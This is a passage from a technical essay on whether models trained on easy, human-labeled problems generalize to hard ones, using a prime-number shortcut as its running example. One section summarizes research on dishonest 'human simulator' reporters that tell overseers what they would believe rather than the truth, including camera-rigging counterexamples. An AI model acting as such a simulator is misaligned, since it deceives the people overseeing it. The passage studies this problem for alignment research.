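Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it can't replace either of the other assumptions and adds nothing when both hold. The 2007 paper was more optimistic. It acknowledged that one can construct a labeling rule that fits the model's family on the source and not on the target, but argued that this shouldn't happen in realistic problems because the true rule is usually about equally simple in both domains. That is plausible for primes, since the definition is the same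 above 120 as below. But dividing by four primes is also equally simple in both ranges, so the true rule's simplicity doesn't rule out a simple competing rule.

### When the easy and hard regions overlap

Difficulty usually increases gradually, and a training set may contain some hard problems with reliable labels. Suppose that 5% of the training examples are hard numbers, drawn evenly from 121 to 1000 and correctly labeled. Every hard number now has positive probability in the source, so its importance weight is defined. If the target contains only hard numbers, that weight is 20, and the easy numbers still have weight 0.

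These examples can also refute s, but it takes 836 training examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one number from the disagreement set.

Overlap matters most on the disagreement set. If a company drops every hard number that the supervisor mislabels and keeps the other 817, all correctly labeled, the training data cover 92.8% of the hard numbers. For a learner that fits all the labels, the worst possible error falls from 100% to 7.2%, the share of hard numbers still missing. But a model that follows s still gets all the missing numbers wrong.

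Two of the bounds generalize this calculation. Johansson and colleagues use importance weights wherever the source density is at least a chosen ε, and assume the worst possible loss elsewhere. A smaller ε leaves less of the target uncovered but allows larger weights, which make the estimate less stable. Germain and colleagues include a separate term for the part of the target outside the source, and this term must be small for adaptation to succeed. If the source and target share no inputs, the main bound of Johansson and colleagues is again uninformative.

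Overlap is little help when the source almost never produces the inputs that matter. The impossibility paper points out that its examples would behave the same way if every input missing from the source had a tiny probability there. If hard numbers made up one training example in a billion, importance weights would exist, but a data set of a million examples would probably contain no hard number.

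In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabeled target problems, which helps when hard problems are plentiful and only their labels are scarce.

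### Extrapolating beyond the training problems

Without overlap, any guarantee requires an assumption that connects the hard labels to the easy ones. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed without such an assumption. For numerical predictions, *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) states the assumption explicitly and calculates the range of values it permits outside the training data. For example, if a quantity is 5 at the edge of the data and can't change by more than 2 per unit, it must lie between 3 and 7 one unit further out.

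*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a measure of what remains open, called extrapolation uncertainty. Among the models in a family that fit the training inputs perfectly, it is the worst performance on test inputs up to a distance δ away. The uncertainty is 0 at δ = 0 and never decreases as δ increases. If distance is measured along the number line, the family containing f and s reaches the maximum at δ = 1, because s fits every number up to 120 but mislabels 121.

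*Into the danger zone* (2026) gives the strongest recent guarantee. It proves how fast the error falls for estimators that extrapolate well beyond their training range, and in some cases the rates are the best possible. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which each variable runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs can follow any distribution inside a larger box. The unknown function must be holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness that makes it equal to a power series around each point. The estimators must also be given roughly how far the test inputs extend, and unbounded test distributions are much harder to handle.

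Smoothness of this kind helps because it links a function's values at distant points. *ANGLE* (2026), a paper on predicting angles, uses the classical identity theorem, by which two analytic functions that agree on a small interval agree everywhere on a connected domain. With imperfect data, though, tiny differences can grow quickly outside the interval. The term 0.001 · x²⁰ is at most 0.001 between −1 and 1 but exceeds 1,000 at x = 2. Extrapolation is stable only if something limits such terms, which is why the rates in *Into the danger zone* depend on how regular the function is and how far out the test inputs lie.

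None of this applies to the prime numbers, because the easy numbers are isolated points rather than an interval. Smooth functions can agree on all of them and differ at 121. For example, the product (x − 2)(x − 3) ⋯ (x − 120) is holomorphic and equals 0 at every easy number, so adding a nonzero constant multiple of it to a function changes the value at 121 but not at any easy number.

Other recent results rely on different structure. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) predicts the effects of combinations from data in which only one factor varies at a time. It assumes that random noise enters before the unknown function g acts, so that y = g(x + noise). The noise sometimes pushes the input to g beyond the observed range of x, and the outputs then carry information about g outside that range. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses the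 mathematics of rare, extreme values to predict at points far from the training data. Expansion conditions, discussed in the next section, link problems to their neighbors.

For the primes, it would be enough to assume a limited set of possible shortcuts. Suppose the labels follow either f or a rule that divides only by the first k primes, with k at most 3. The correct labels for 9, 25 and 49 rule out all three shortcuts, so only f remains and the easy data determine every hard label. If k can also be 4, the supervisor's rule becomes possible, and the easy data no longer determine the label for 121.

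## What makes a learner follow one rule rather than the other

Take the rule that labels n prime if no prime up to k divides it, or if n is itself one of those primes. The supervisor uses this rule with k = 7. The correct labels for 9, 25 and 49 refute it for k = 2, 3 and 5, but every larger k fits all the numbers from 2 to 120. Up to 1000, the rules that remain give eight different sets of labels:

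| Largest prime tested (k) | Most divisions per number | First mistake | Mistakes from 121 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 121 | 63 |
| 11 | 5 | 169 | 43 |
| 13 | 6 | 289 | 27 |
| 17 | 7 | 361 | 17 |
| 19 | 8 | 529 | 9 |
| 23 | 9 | 841 | 3 |
| 29 | 10 | 961 | 1 |
| 31 | 11 | none | 0 |

Among values of k up to 31, only k = 31 agrees with f all the way to 1000. Larger values change nothing in this range, because the next possible mistake is 37 · 37 = 1369.

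Easy data identify f within a set of candidate rules only if every candidate that agrees with f on the easy region also agrees with it on the hard one. Learning theorists call the candidates that still fit the data the "version space". Here it contains eight rules, seven of which are wrong on at least one input.

The order of labeling determines how many more labels it takes to refute those seven. Someone who labels the numbers in increasing order has to reach 961 to refute k = 29, whereas starting with 961 refutes all seven at once.

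*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this dependence on order is unavoidable. In its setting, labels arrive in stages, for instance from easy problems to hard ones, and the learner has to recover the true rule on every possible input. If there are infinitely many inputs and at least three candidate rules, then for any number M, some order of the inputs prevents any learner from identifying every candidate from the first M labels. With two possible labels, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If those inputs come first, the first M labels can't distinguish the two rules.

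A guarantee therefore has to specify the order as well as the candidate rules. Yang and colleagues cite one for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If the true rule needs at most q states, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine it. That result applies to going from short strings to long ones and doesn't carry over to an order based on, say, how hard a theorem is to prove.

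A learner can also be right without ruling out the alternatives. Suppose it goes through a list of candidates and outputs the first one that fits. If k = 31 is first on the list, the learner labels every number up to 1000 correctly from the start. If the list is ordered from small k to large, the learner follows the supervisor's rule until it sees the true label of 121. Neural networks don't keep such a list, but their training favors some functions over others, which has much the same effect.

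### Simplest by which measure?

The obvious preference is for simple rules, but which rule is simplest depends on the measure. Of the eight rules, the supervisor's needs the fewest divisions, while the true rule, "no divisor but 1 and itself", has the shortest definition. In Python, the true rule f can be written as `all(n % d for d in range(2, n))` (31 characters) and the supervisor's rule s as `all(n % d or n == d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7))` (42 characters). But to confirm that 997 is prime, the shorter program performs 995 divisions and the longer one performs four.

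A rule's length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in function for the greatest common divisor, the supervisor's rule for numbers 8 and above shrinks to `gcd(n, 210) == 1`, which is 16 characters.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1946. In its version, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Grue looks needlessly complicated only to people who already have a word for green. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green thereafter) would need the date to define green.

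Aaronson and colleagues propose counting the features of the input that a rule depends on. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove a guarantee for rules that use at most k of n features. With a number of examples of roughly

(d + k · log n) / ε

every such rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε on the target, where d is the VC dimension of the rules on any k features. The source and target must agree on the joint distribution of the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. All other features may change arbitrarily.

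A preference for fewer features can also lead a learner to the supervisor's rule, s. Each number from 32 to 1000 can be described by eleven yes-or-no features, which record whether each prime up to 31 divides it. The true rule uses all eleven features, and s uses four. No rule with fewer than four fits the easy numbers, so a learner that uses as few as possible picks s. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's condition on the distributions fails here. The number 121 is divisible by 11 but by no smaller prime, a combination of features that no number from 32 to 120 has.

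Sparse rules transferred better in a test on census data. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on data from Texas. A model with about 100 features reached 86.8% balanced accuracy in Texas, and one with about 700 reached 77.3%, although the two did almost equally well on new data from California. Many of the extra features came from unrelated prediction tasks. With harder problems, the true rule may need the extra features.

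Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, use a score R(β) for the parameters β of a model, such as the sum of their squares. They assume that the true parameters have the lowest score among all those that fit the source perfectly, by some margin Δ. A learner that minimizes

training loss + λ · R(β)

for a suitable weight λ then approaches the truth even on inputs the source lacks. Its excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and part of the bound grows in proportion to 1/Δ² as the margin narrows. But the learner sees only the scores. If s had the lowest score, the same procedure would approach s.

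Ge and colleagues' evidence that truth scores lowest comes from a small network that learned to copy points near four corners of a cube. It also copied points near the other four corners, where it had no training data. They then trained other networks to copy near the first four corners and do something else near the rest, such as shifting or swapping the outputs. These networks ended up with larger weights than the first. However, copying is an especially simple task and the alternatives were deliberate distortions of it, so the experiment didn't include a shortcut that is easier to compute than the truth.

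Much of a learner's preference for one rule comes from choices made before it is trained on the easy labels. According to *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler, 2026), a network's input features, architecture and pretraining can determine how it extrapolates while barely changing its performance inside the training range.

### The case that pretrained models lean toward the truth

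The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that developers can't tell in advance whether training will produce an honest model or a simulator of its evaluator. Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect honesty, or at least accuracy, from models that have already learned a lot. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the things the model already represents is wanted, rather than teach it something new.

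For example, suppose a network has already learned to compute the smallest prime factor of any number. The true rule then takes a single comparison, because n is prime if its smallest prime factor is n itself. For this network, f is as easy to compute for 961 as for 49, and a handful of labels might be enough to find it. A network without this ability would have to learn to divide, and dividing by four primes could well be easier to learn than dividing by eleven.

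Two findings from the weak-to-strong experiments fit this account. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller ones did, even though larger networks should be better able to fit arbitrary mistakes. Training on the weak labels also made the correct answers easier to recover from the model's internal activations. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. Trained on true labels, the probe reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on the model trained with weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

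One objection is that a model trained on human writing also learns what people believe, including their mistakes. The supervisor labels n prime if its smallest factor is n itself or is greater than 7, so a network that represents the smallest factor can compute the supervisor's label almost as easily as the true one. A few labels on easy problems would fit both rules.

Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their large models had not learned to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The experiments may therefore understate how much of a problem imitation will be with human supervisors.

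They also worry that the large models had already seen similar tasks, with answers, in their pretraining text. To test this, they used image models that had learned from pictures without labels, and these also outperformed a weaker supervisor. This result addresses the worry about leaked answers but not the one about human mistakes, since the image models hadn't learned to predict people either.

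### The case that simulating a person is easier

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would make training prefer the direct translator. They first consider penalizing complexity. Intuitively, this should favor the translator, because it needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world.

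The counterexample is a predictor that keeps getting bigger. The model of the human stays the same size, but the dictionary may have to grow. If the predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields, answering how many people are in it means translating from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and so on up to bodies. At some point the dictionary could be more complex than the model of the human.

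A penalty on computation runs into a similar problem. The simulator has to compute from scratch what a person would conclude, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, the simulator needs only a modest, fixed amount of computation, while the translator might have to read a large part of a predictor with 10¹³ variables. In the prime example, the supervisor's rule needs at most four divisions, but trial division that gets every answer right needs more as the numbers grow.

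The report also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on facts that the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because a viewer's answer depends on whether the rip becomes visible.

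A more careful thief defeats this penalty by rigging the camera first and stealing the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, a viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or the viewer is sure to think so can answer earlier than the translator, but it will be wrong if the theft happens.

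Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since a simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video, while a dictionary works for only one. But a simulator could memorize its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other, which is easy if the predictor has a short description. Developers could also check whether a reporter's answers about different situations are consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find consistent answers, though they don't know whether finding them would take less computation than telling the truth.

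These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but not that it usually would. The report describes penalties on computation as fairly promising, because a well-chosen set of difficult training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

An optimist can add that the translation may be short in mathematics, because "composite" has an exact definition and a model that solves problems about factors has a use for the concept. The report answers this kind of optimism by pointing out that existing language models already contain much computation that researchers can't interpret. A model could find factors by a method that never produces anything as tidy as "the smallest factor of n".

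### When similar problems must get the same answer

Some formal results connect hard problems to easy ones without addressing simplicity. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) bound a learner's error on problems with no training labels, which they call coverage expansion. In their example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if it appears less often, and leaves all other reviews unlabeled.

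Let A be the set of labeled items and B the set of unlabeled ones, and let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the subsets of items whose true label is i. Each item x has a neighborhood N(x) of similar items, such as its paraphrases. A learned rule h is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbors the same label.

The main assumption is that mistakes on unlabeled items have many labeled neighbors. For any candidate rule, let U be the items in Bᵢ that it gets wrong and at which it is robust. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, whenever U makes up more than a share q of Bᵢ,

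P(N(U) | Aᵢ) > c · P(U | Bᵢ)

This makes mistakes on B show up in training. Suppose that all the labels in A are correct and that h errs on a share e of Aᵢ. If h is robust and wrong on U, it gives the same wrong label to every neighbor of U in Aᵢ. Expansion implies that these neighbors make up more than c · P(U | Bᵢ) of Aᵢ, so P(U | Bᵢ) is at most e/c, unless U is smaller than q to begin with. Adding the items at which h isn't robust gives

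error of h on Bᵢ ≤ P(h not robust | Bᵢ) + max{ q, e/c }

Theorem 4.2 of Lang and colleagues allows a share αᵢ of the labels in Aᵢ to be wrong, as long as it is below one half. It assumes expansion toward the correctly labeled items and a matching condition for the mislabeled ones. With e now the share of Aᵢ on which h disagrees with the supervisor, it also requires e + P(h not robust | Bᵢ) < c(1 − q − αᵢ). The bound becomes

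error of h on Bᵢ ≤ (1 + αᵢ/(1 − 2αᵢ)) · P(h not robust | Bᵢ) + max{ q, (e − cαᵢ)/(c(1 − 2αᵢ)) }

In the test on film reviews, the neighbors were paraphrases written by a language model. For unlabeled positive reviews, the theorem bounded the error at 33%, and the worst training run reached 29%. The student in this test used a pretrained representation of each review's meaning. A student that only counts words could instead put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which would fit the labels perfectly but be useless for every other review.

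The theorem doesn't show that a learner prefers f to s, because the expansion assumption already excludes the kind of s that would be a problem. Suppose s agrees with f on all of A, gives neighbors the same label, and is wrong on more than a share q of Bᵢ. Its mistakes in Bᵢ can't have neighbors in Aᵢ, because s would get those neighbors wrong too, and s agrees with f there. The left side of the expansion condition is then zero, and the condition fails.

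The prime numbers are an example of this. Call two numbers from 8 up neighbors if they leave the same remainder when divided by 210. The supervisor's rule gives neighbors the same label and fits every easy number. Its 63 mistakes are all composites, and none has an easy composite as a neighbor. Expansion can therefore hold only if q is at least 63/742, or 8.5%, which is the share of hard composites that the supervisor gets wrong.

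Linking problems that share a true answer but not the supervisor's answer would favor the truth. For example, someone who can't factor 899 may still see that 30² − 1, which is the same number, equals (30 − 1) · (30 + 1) and is therefore composite. If a learner has the label for "Is 30² − 1 prime?" and must answer equivalent questions alike, it has to call 899 composite. Smoothness alone only carries the easy labels over to problems that look similar.

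Developers would have trouble checking this condition for hard problems. Sorting items into Aᵢ and Bᵢ requires their true labels, and Lang and colleagues could only estimate c with a heuristic search, which may miss the candidate rule with the lowest value.

### Problems that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest that the links between easy and hard problems might come from items that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only a stronger model can use. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these items correctly, and the stronger model can learn from them what the hard pattern means. It can then label items that contain only the hard pattern. Overlap density is the share of items with both patterns.

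The easy numbers contain such overlaps. The nine multiples of 11 from 22 to 110 all have a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, so the supervisor correctly labels them composite. A learner that also detects the factor 11 could generalize to larger multiples of 11 and so classify 121 correctly. Larger primes have fewer such multiples. There are eight for 13 but only two for 31 (62 and 93), so a learner would have little evidence that 961 is composite.

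The theory makes three assumptions. Every item splits into an easy part and a hard part, the supervisor uses only the easy part, and its error rate is much higher on items without an easy pattern (ε₂) than on items with one (ε₁). The main theorem also assumes (c, q)-expansion, here between the hard-only items that the supervisor gets wrong and the overlap items that it gets right. For items with a given true label, a simplified version states that

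error of h on hard-only items ≤ a + ε₂ − 2cε₂ · (1 − b − r)

where a is how often h disagrees with the supervisor on hard-only items, b is how often it does so on correctly labeled overlap items, and r is the share of those overlap items at which h isn't robust. The first two terms are a trivial bound, since h can be wrong only where it departs from the supervisor or the supervisor is wrong. The last term is the gain from overlap. With ε₂ = 40%, a = 30%, c = 0.8 and b + r = 10%, the bound is 12.4%, well below the supervisor's 40%.

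In this theorem, the student also trains on the supervisor's labels for hard-only items. Shin and colleagues prove another version for hard items without labels. Their experiments controlled how much overlapping data the student received, and generalization was stronger when the student received more.

Overlap gives a learner the chance to find the true rule, but it doesn't rule out the supervisor's rule. The shortcut fits the labels of all nine multiples of 11, because each also has a small factor. The second assumption even implies a systematic error, because a supervisor that ignores hard patterns must give the same label to every item that has only hard patterns. In the prime example, the supervisor labels every number from 8 up as prime if it has no small factor. A learner that relies only on easy patterns will make the same error.

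### What gradient training favors

Whether a learner uses the hard pattern depends partly on how it trains. Suppose a model's score is w₁ times the strength of an easy pattern plus w₂ times the strength of a hard one, and the target score is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. In the training data, the easy pattern has strength 1 and the hard pattern has strength ½ for every item in the first class, and these strengths are −1 and −½ in the second. Any weights with w₁ + ½ · w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly.

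Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If both weights start at zero, each step changes them in proportion to the strength of their patterns, so w₂ is always half of w₁ and training ends at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. An item of the first class with only the hard pattern then scores 0.2, which is on the correct side of zero. A learner that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, a common way to favor using few features, ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It scores the same item 0, which gives no basis for choosing a label.

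When training stops can also matter. Suppose the training set also includes items with only the easy pattern, and the loss is squared error. A perfect fit now requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient descent first raises w₂ and then slowly brings it back to zero, so the hard pattern affects the learner's predictions only if training stops early.

Recent theoretical work finds related effects in larger models trained on a weaker model's labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a two-layer network that learns from a linear one. When data are abundant, the student corrects some of its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. When data are scarce, the student overfits, and whether this does harm depends on how much data there is.

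*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer learns. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the student's improvement over the teacher can be smaller or disappear.

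*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) comes closest to the argument about pretraining. In one of the paper's models, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture. Moniri and Hassani also prove that a student can beat its teacher if the student's regularization, the penalty that restrains its weights, suits the true function better than the teacher's does.

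In all of these models, the student improves on a teacher whose limitations come from its size, architecture or training. Human mistakes may be different. Dividing by four primes is a short rule that a network could learn quickly, so stopping training early might preserve the supervisor's mistakes instead of removing them.

No general theory yet predicts which rule a learner will follow. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers currently find out which extrapolation gradient descent selects only after the fact. The paper lists a predictive theory as an open problem and proposes starting with a game on a line. A coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so "move right" and "go to the coin" work equally well. The experimenter then puts the coin at a random position in a small fraction ε of the training episodes. An episode with the coin away from the right-hand end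 can distinguish the two policies, just as a true label for 121 distinguishes f from s.

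## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones

Suppose a model trained on correct labels for the numbers 2–120 calls 221 prime, although 221 = 13 · 17. Three explanations fit this error. The first is inability, where the model tries to divide by 13 but gets the arithmetic wrong. The second is that the model imitates the supervisor, who divides only by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and so also calls 221 prime. The third is that the model follows some other rule that fits every easy label, such as dividing by 11 as well as by those four primes.

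Telling them apart requires checking which hard problems the model gets wrong. The table compares five ways of labeling the 880 numbers from 121 to 1000, where the supervisor makes 63 mistakes.

| What the model does above 120 | Accuracy | Gives the supervisor's label on the 63 mistakes | Correct on the other 817 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supervisor's rule | 92.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the true rule, with random slips on 7.2% of numbers | 92.8% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
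| Divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | 95.1% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Calls every number composite | 84.3% | 0% | 83.1% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The models in the top two rows have the same accuracy, so only agreement with the supervisor's particular errors can reveal imitation.

The model that also divides by 11 shares 43 of the supervisor's 63 mistakes, even though it follows a different rule. The 20 it avoids are all on multiples of 11, which reveals its rule. The model that calls everything composite repeats none of the supervisor's mistakes, but only because it never calls anything prime, so the last column matters too.

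Imitation is easier to recognize on problems with many possible answers. With only two labels, every wrong answer in the disagreement set matches the supervisor's. But if the correct answer to a word problem is 36 and the supervisor answers 48, a model could give many other wrong answers, so an answer of 48 is much stronger evidence of a shared mistake.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorts errors in a similar way, for puzzles in which people and models infer a rule from examples and then fill in a grid. It models the wrong answers with programs, and calls a program an "alternative rule" if it reproduces every training output but fails the test, or a "partial match" if it reproduces only some of the training outputs. By these definitions, the supervisor's shortcut is an alternative rule because it fits all 119 easy labels. The hurried crew's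 method of dividing by 2, 3 and 5 is only a partial match because it mislabels the number 49.

### Chess puzzles and school questions

Most easy-to-hard experiments report only accuracy against the truth. In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to find the best first move in chess puzzles. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which is higher the more often human players fail to solve it. The training puzzles were all rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and the hard test puzzles were rated 2000 or more.

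Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy over the whole test set, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, however, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

These models had already been trained on many games by players rated 1800 or higher. Those games record the moves people chose, which are not always the best ones. A wrong move on a hard puzzle could therefore reflect a typical human mistake or a failure to look far enough ahead, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both.

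Burns and colleagues also tried language tasks, using a fixed number of examples and only correct labels. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder training examples, so training only on easy examples lowered accuracy even without labeling errors. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well.

The results of Hase and colleagues a month later were more encouraging. They used four sets of questions and several measures of difficulty, including these:

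| Data set | Subject | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU (part) | Mathematics, science and computing | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | General knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

Some of their models received eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. For others, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations or adjusted a small set of added weights. They then compared three accuracies on the hard test questions:

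Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

"Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy and on hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy with no examples. If Easy is 58%, Hard is 60% and Unsupervised is 50%, training on easy examples recovers 80% of the gap between Unsupervised and Hard. In the experiments, which used models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It sometimes began to fall when the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

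This measure shows how well easy data can replace hard data, but not how many hard questions the model gets right. A model can recover the whole gap and still fail most of them. The measure also doesn't rule out imitation. Suppose an untrained model guesses at the 880 hard numbers and gets 50% right, while training on hard numbers brings it to 100%. A model that follows the supervisor's rule gets 92.8%, so it recovers 86% of the gap, well within the range that Hase and colleagues report.

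They also found that easy training data can be the better choice even when only performance on hard questions matters. This happens when a fixed budget buys more easy examples than hard ones, or when the labels on hard examples contain more errors.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) separated the ability to solve problems from the ability to judge solutions. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard.

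The first experiments tested generators, the models that write solutions. The table shows the accuracy of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, when it writes one solution per problem. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of worked solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Training solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
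| 34 billion | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The test set included problems from all five levels, so these figures may understate the loss on hard ones. Roughly 55% of the problems in MATH are at levels 4 and 5. If the whole 3.2-point loss came from those levels, the loss there would be about 6 points.

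Evaluators, the models that judge solutions, transferred better. Sun and colleagues trained one kind to check each step of a solution and another to predict whether the whole solution was correct, and they also combined the two. They trained the evaluators only on levels 1–3, then used them to score solutions to harder problems. The scores can be used for weighted voting, which picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. Suppose a generator writes five solutions, three with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15. A majority vote picks 12. If the evaluator scores the first three 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the other two 0.7 and 0.8, the totals are 0.6 and 1.5, so weighted voting picks 15.

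Given the same number of solutions, this kind of selection beat a plain majority vote, especially on hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when an evaluator chose among 1,024 solutions. Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is adjusted toward those that earn more reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, more than the 31.4% from fine-tuning on solutions from all levels. The training included hard questions, but no human solutions to them.

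Sun and colleagues had expected evaluators to transfer better because judging a solution is usually easier than finding one. Finding a factor of 899 takes a search, while checking that 29 · 31 = 899 takes one multiplication, which someone who has learned to multiply small numbers can probably do.

But better answers don't show that the evaluator follows the truth rather than the supervisor. An evaluator that followed the four-prime shortcut would still judge 92.8% of the hard numbers correctly, so using it to choose answers would usually raise accuracy too. It would do harm only on the 63 numbers in the disagreement set.

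### Ten levels of difficulty

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues used a finer scale and let models rather than people determine what counts as hard. They collected the published results of thousands of language models on six data sets and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The fit estimates both from the record of which models answered which questions correctly.

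They then sorted each data set by difficulty into ten equal-sized bins. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin and less as the gap grew. At large gaps, models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale onward. Transfer from hard to easy was also limited. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on easy ones.

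The pattern varied between data sets. On ARC, training on almost any bin had little effect on performance in any test bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

Some bins are small. GSM8K's 1,319 questions give about 132 per bin, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. A small change in one bin could therefore be noise, but the decline with distance recurs across models and data sets, which is stronger evidence. The hardest bins may also contain questions that look hard only because their answer keys are wrong.

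Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty estimates with human measures and found that the two were mostly weakly correlated. The strongest rank correlation was 0.56 (1 would mean identical rankings), between estimated difficulty and answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but at −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models.

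People who supervise models can therefore make mistakes on different problems than the models do. A problem that confuses people may be easy for a model, which could answer correctly but might still give the answer people would give. Sorting problems by how hard they are for models is a good way to study capability, but it can put the line between easy and hard problems in the wrong place for a test of imitation.

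### Reinforcement learning on short and long problems

The training method also affects how far a model transfers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems in which they had to find the shortest time needed to finish a task. Suppose boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 8 but can't start until both are done. The shortest time is 18 minutes, because the chopping can happen while the water heats. The general method is to draw the steps as a graph and find the path with the longest total time.

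In an additional experiment, they trained Qwen models only on graphs with at most 14 steps and connections in total, 802 problems in all, and tested them on larger graphs as well. They compared four training methods:

- Plain fine-tuning on questions and final answers.
- Distillation, in which the model learns from reasoning written by a larger model, after the researchers remove solutions with wrong answers.
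- STaR, in which the model learns from its own written reasoning, again keeping only solutions that reach the correct answer.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise.

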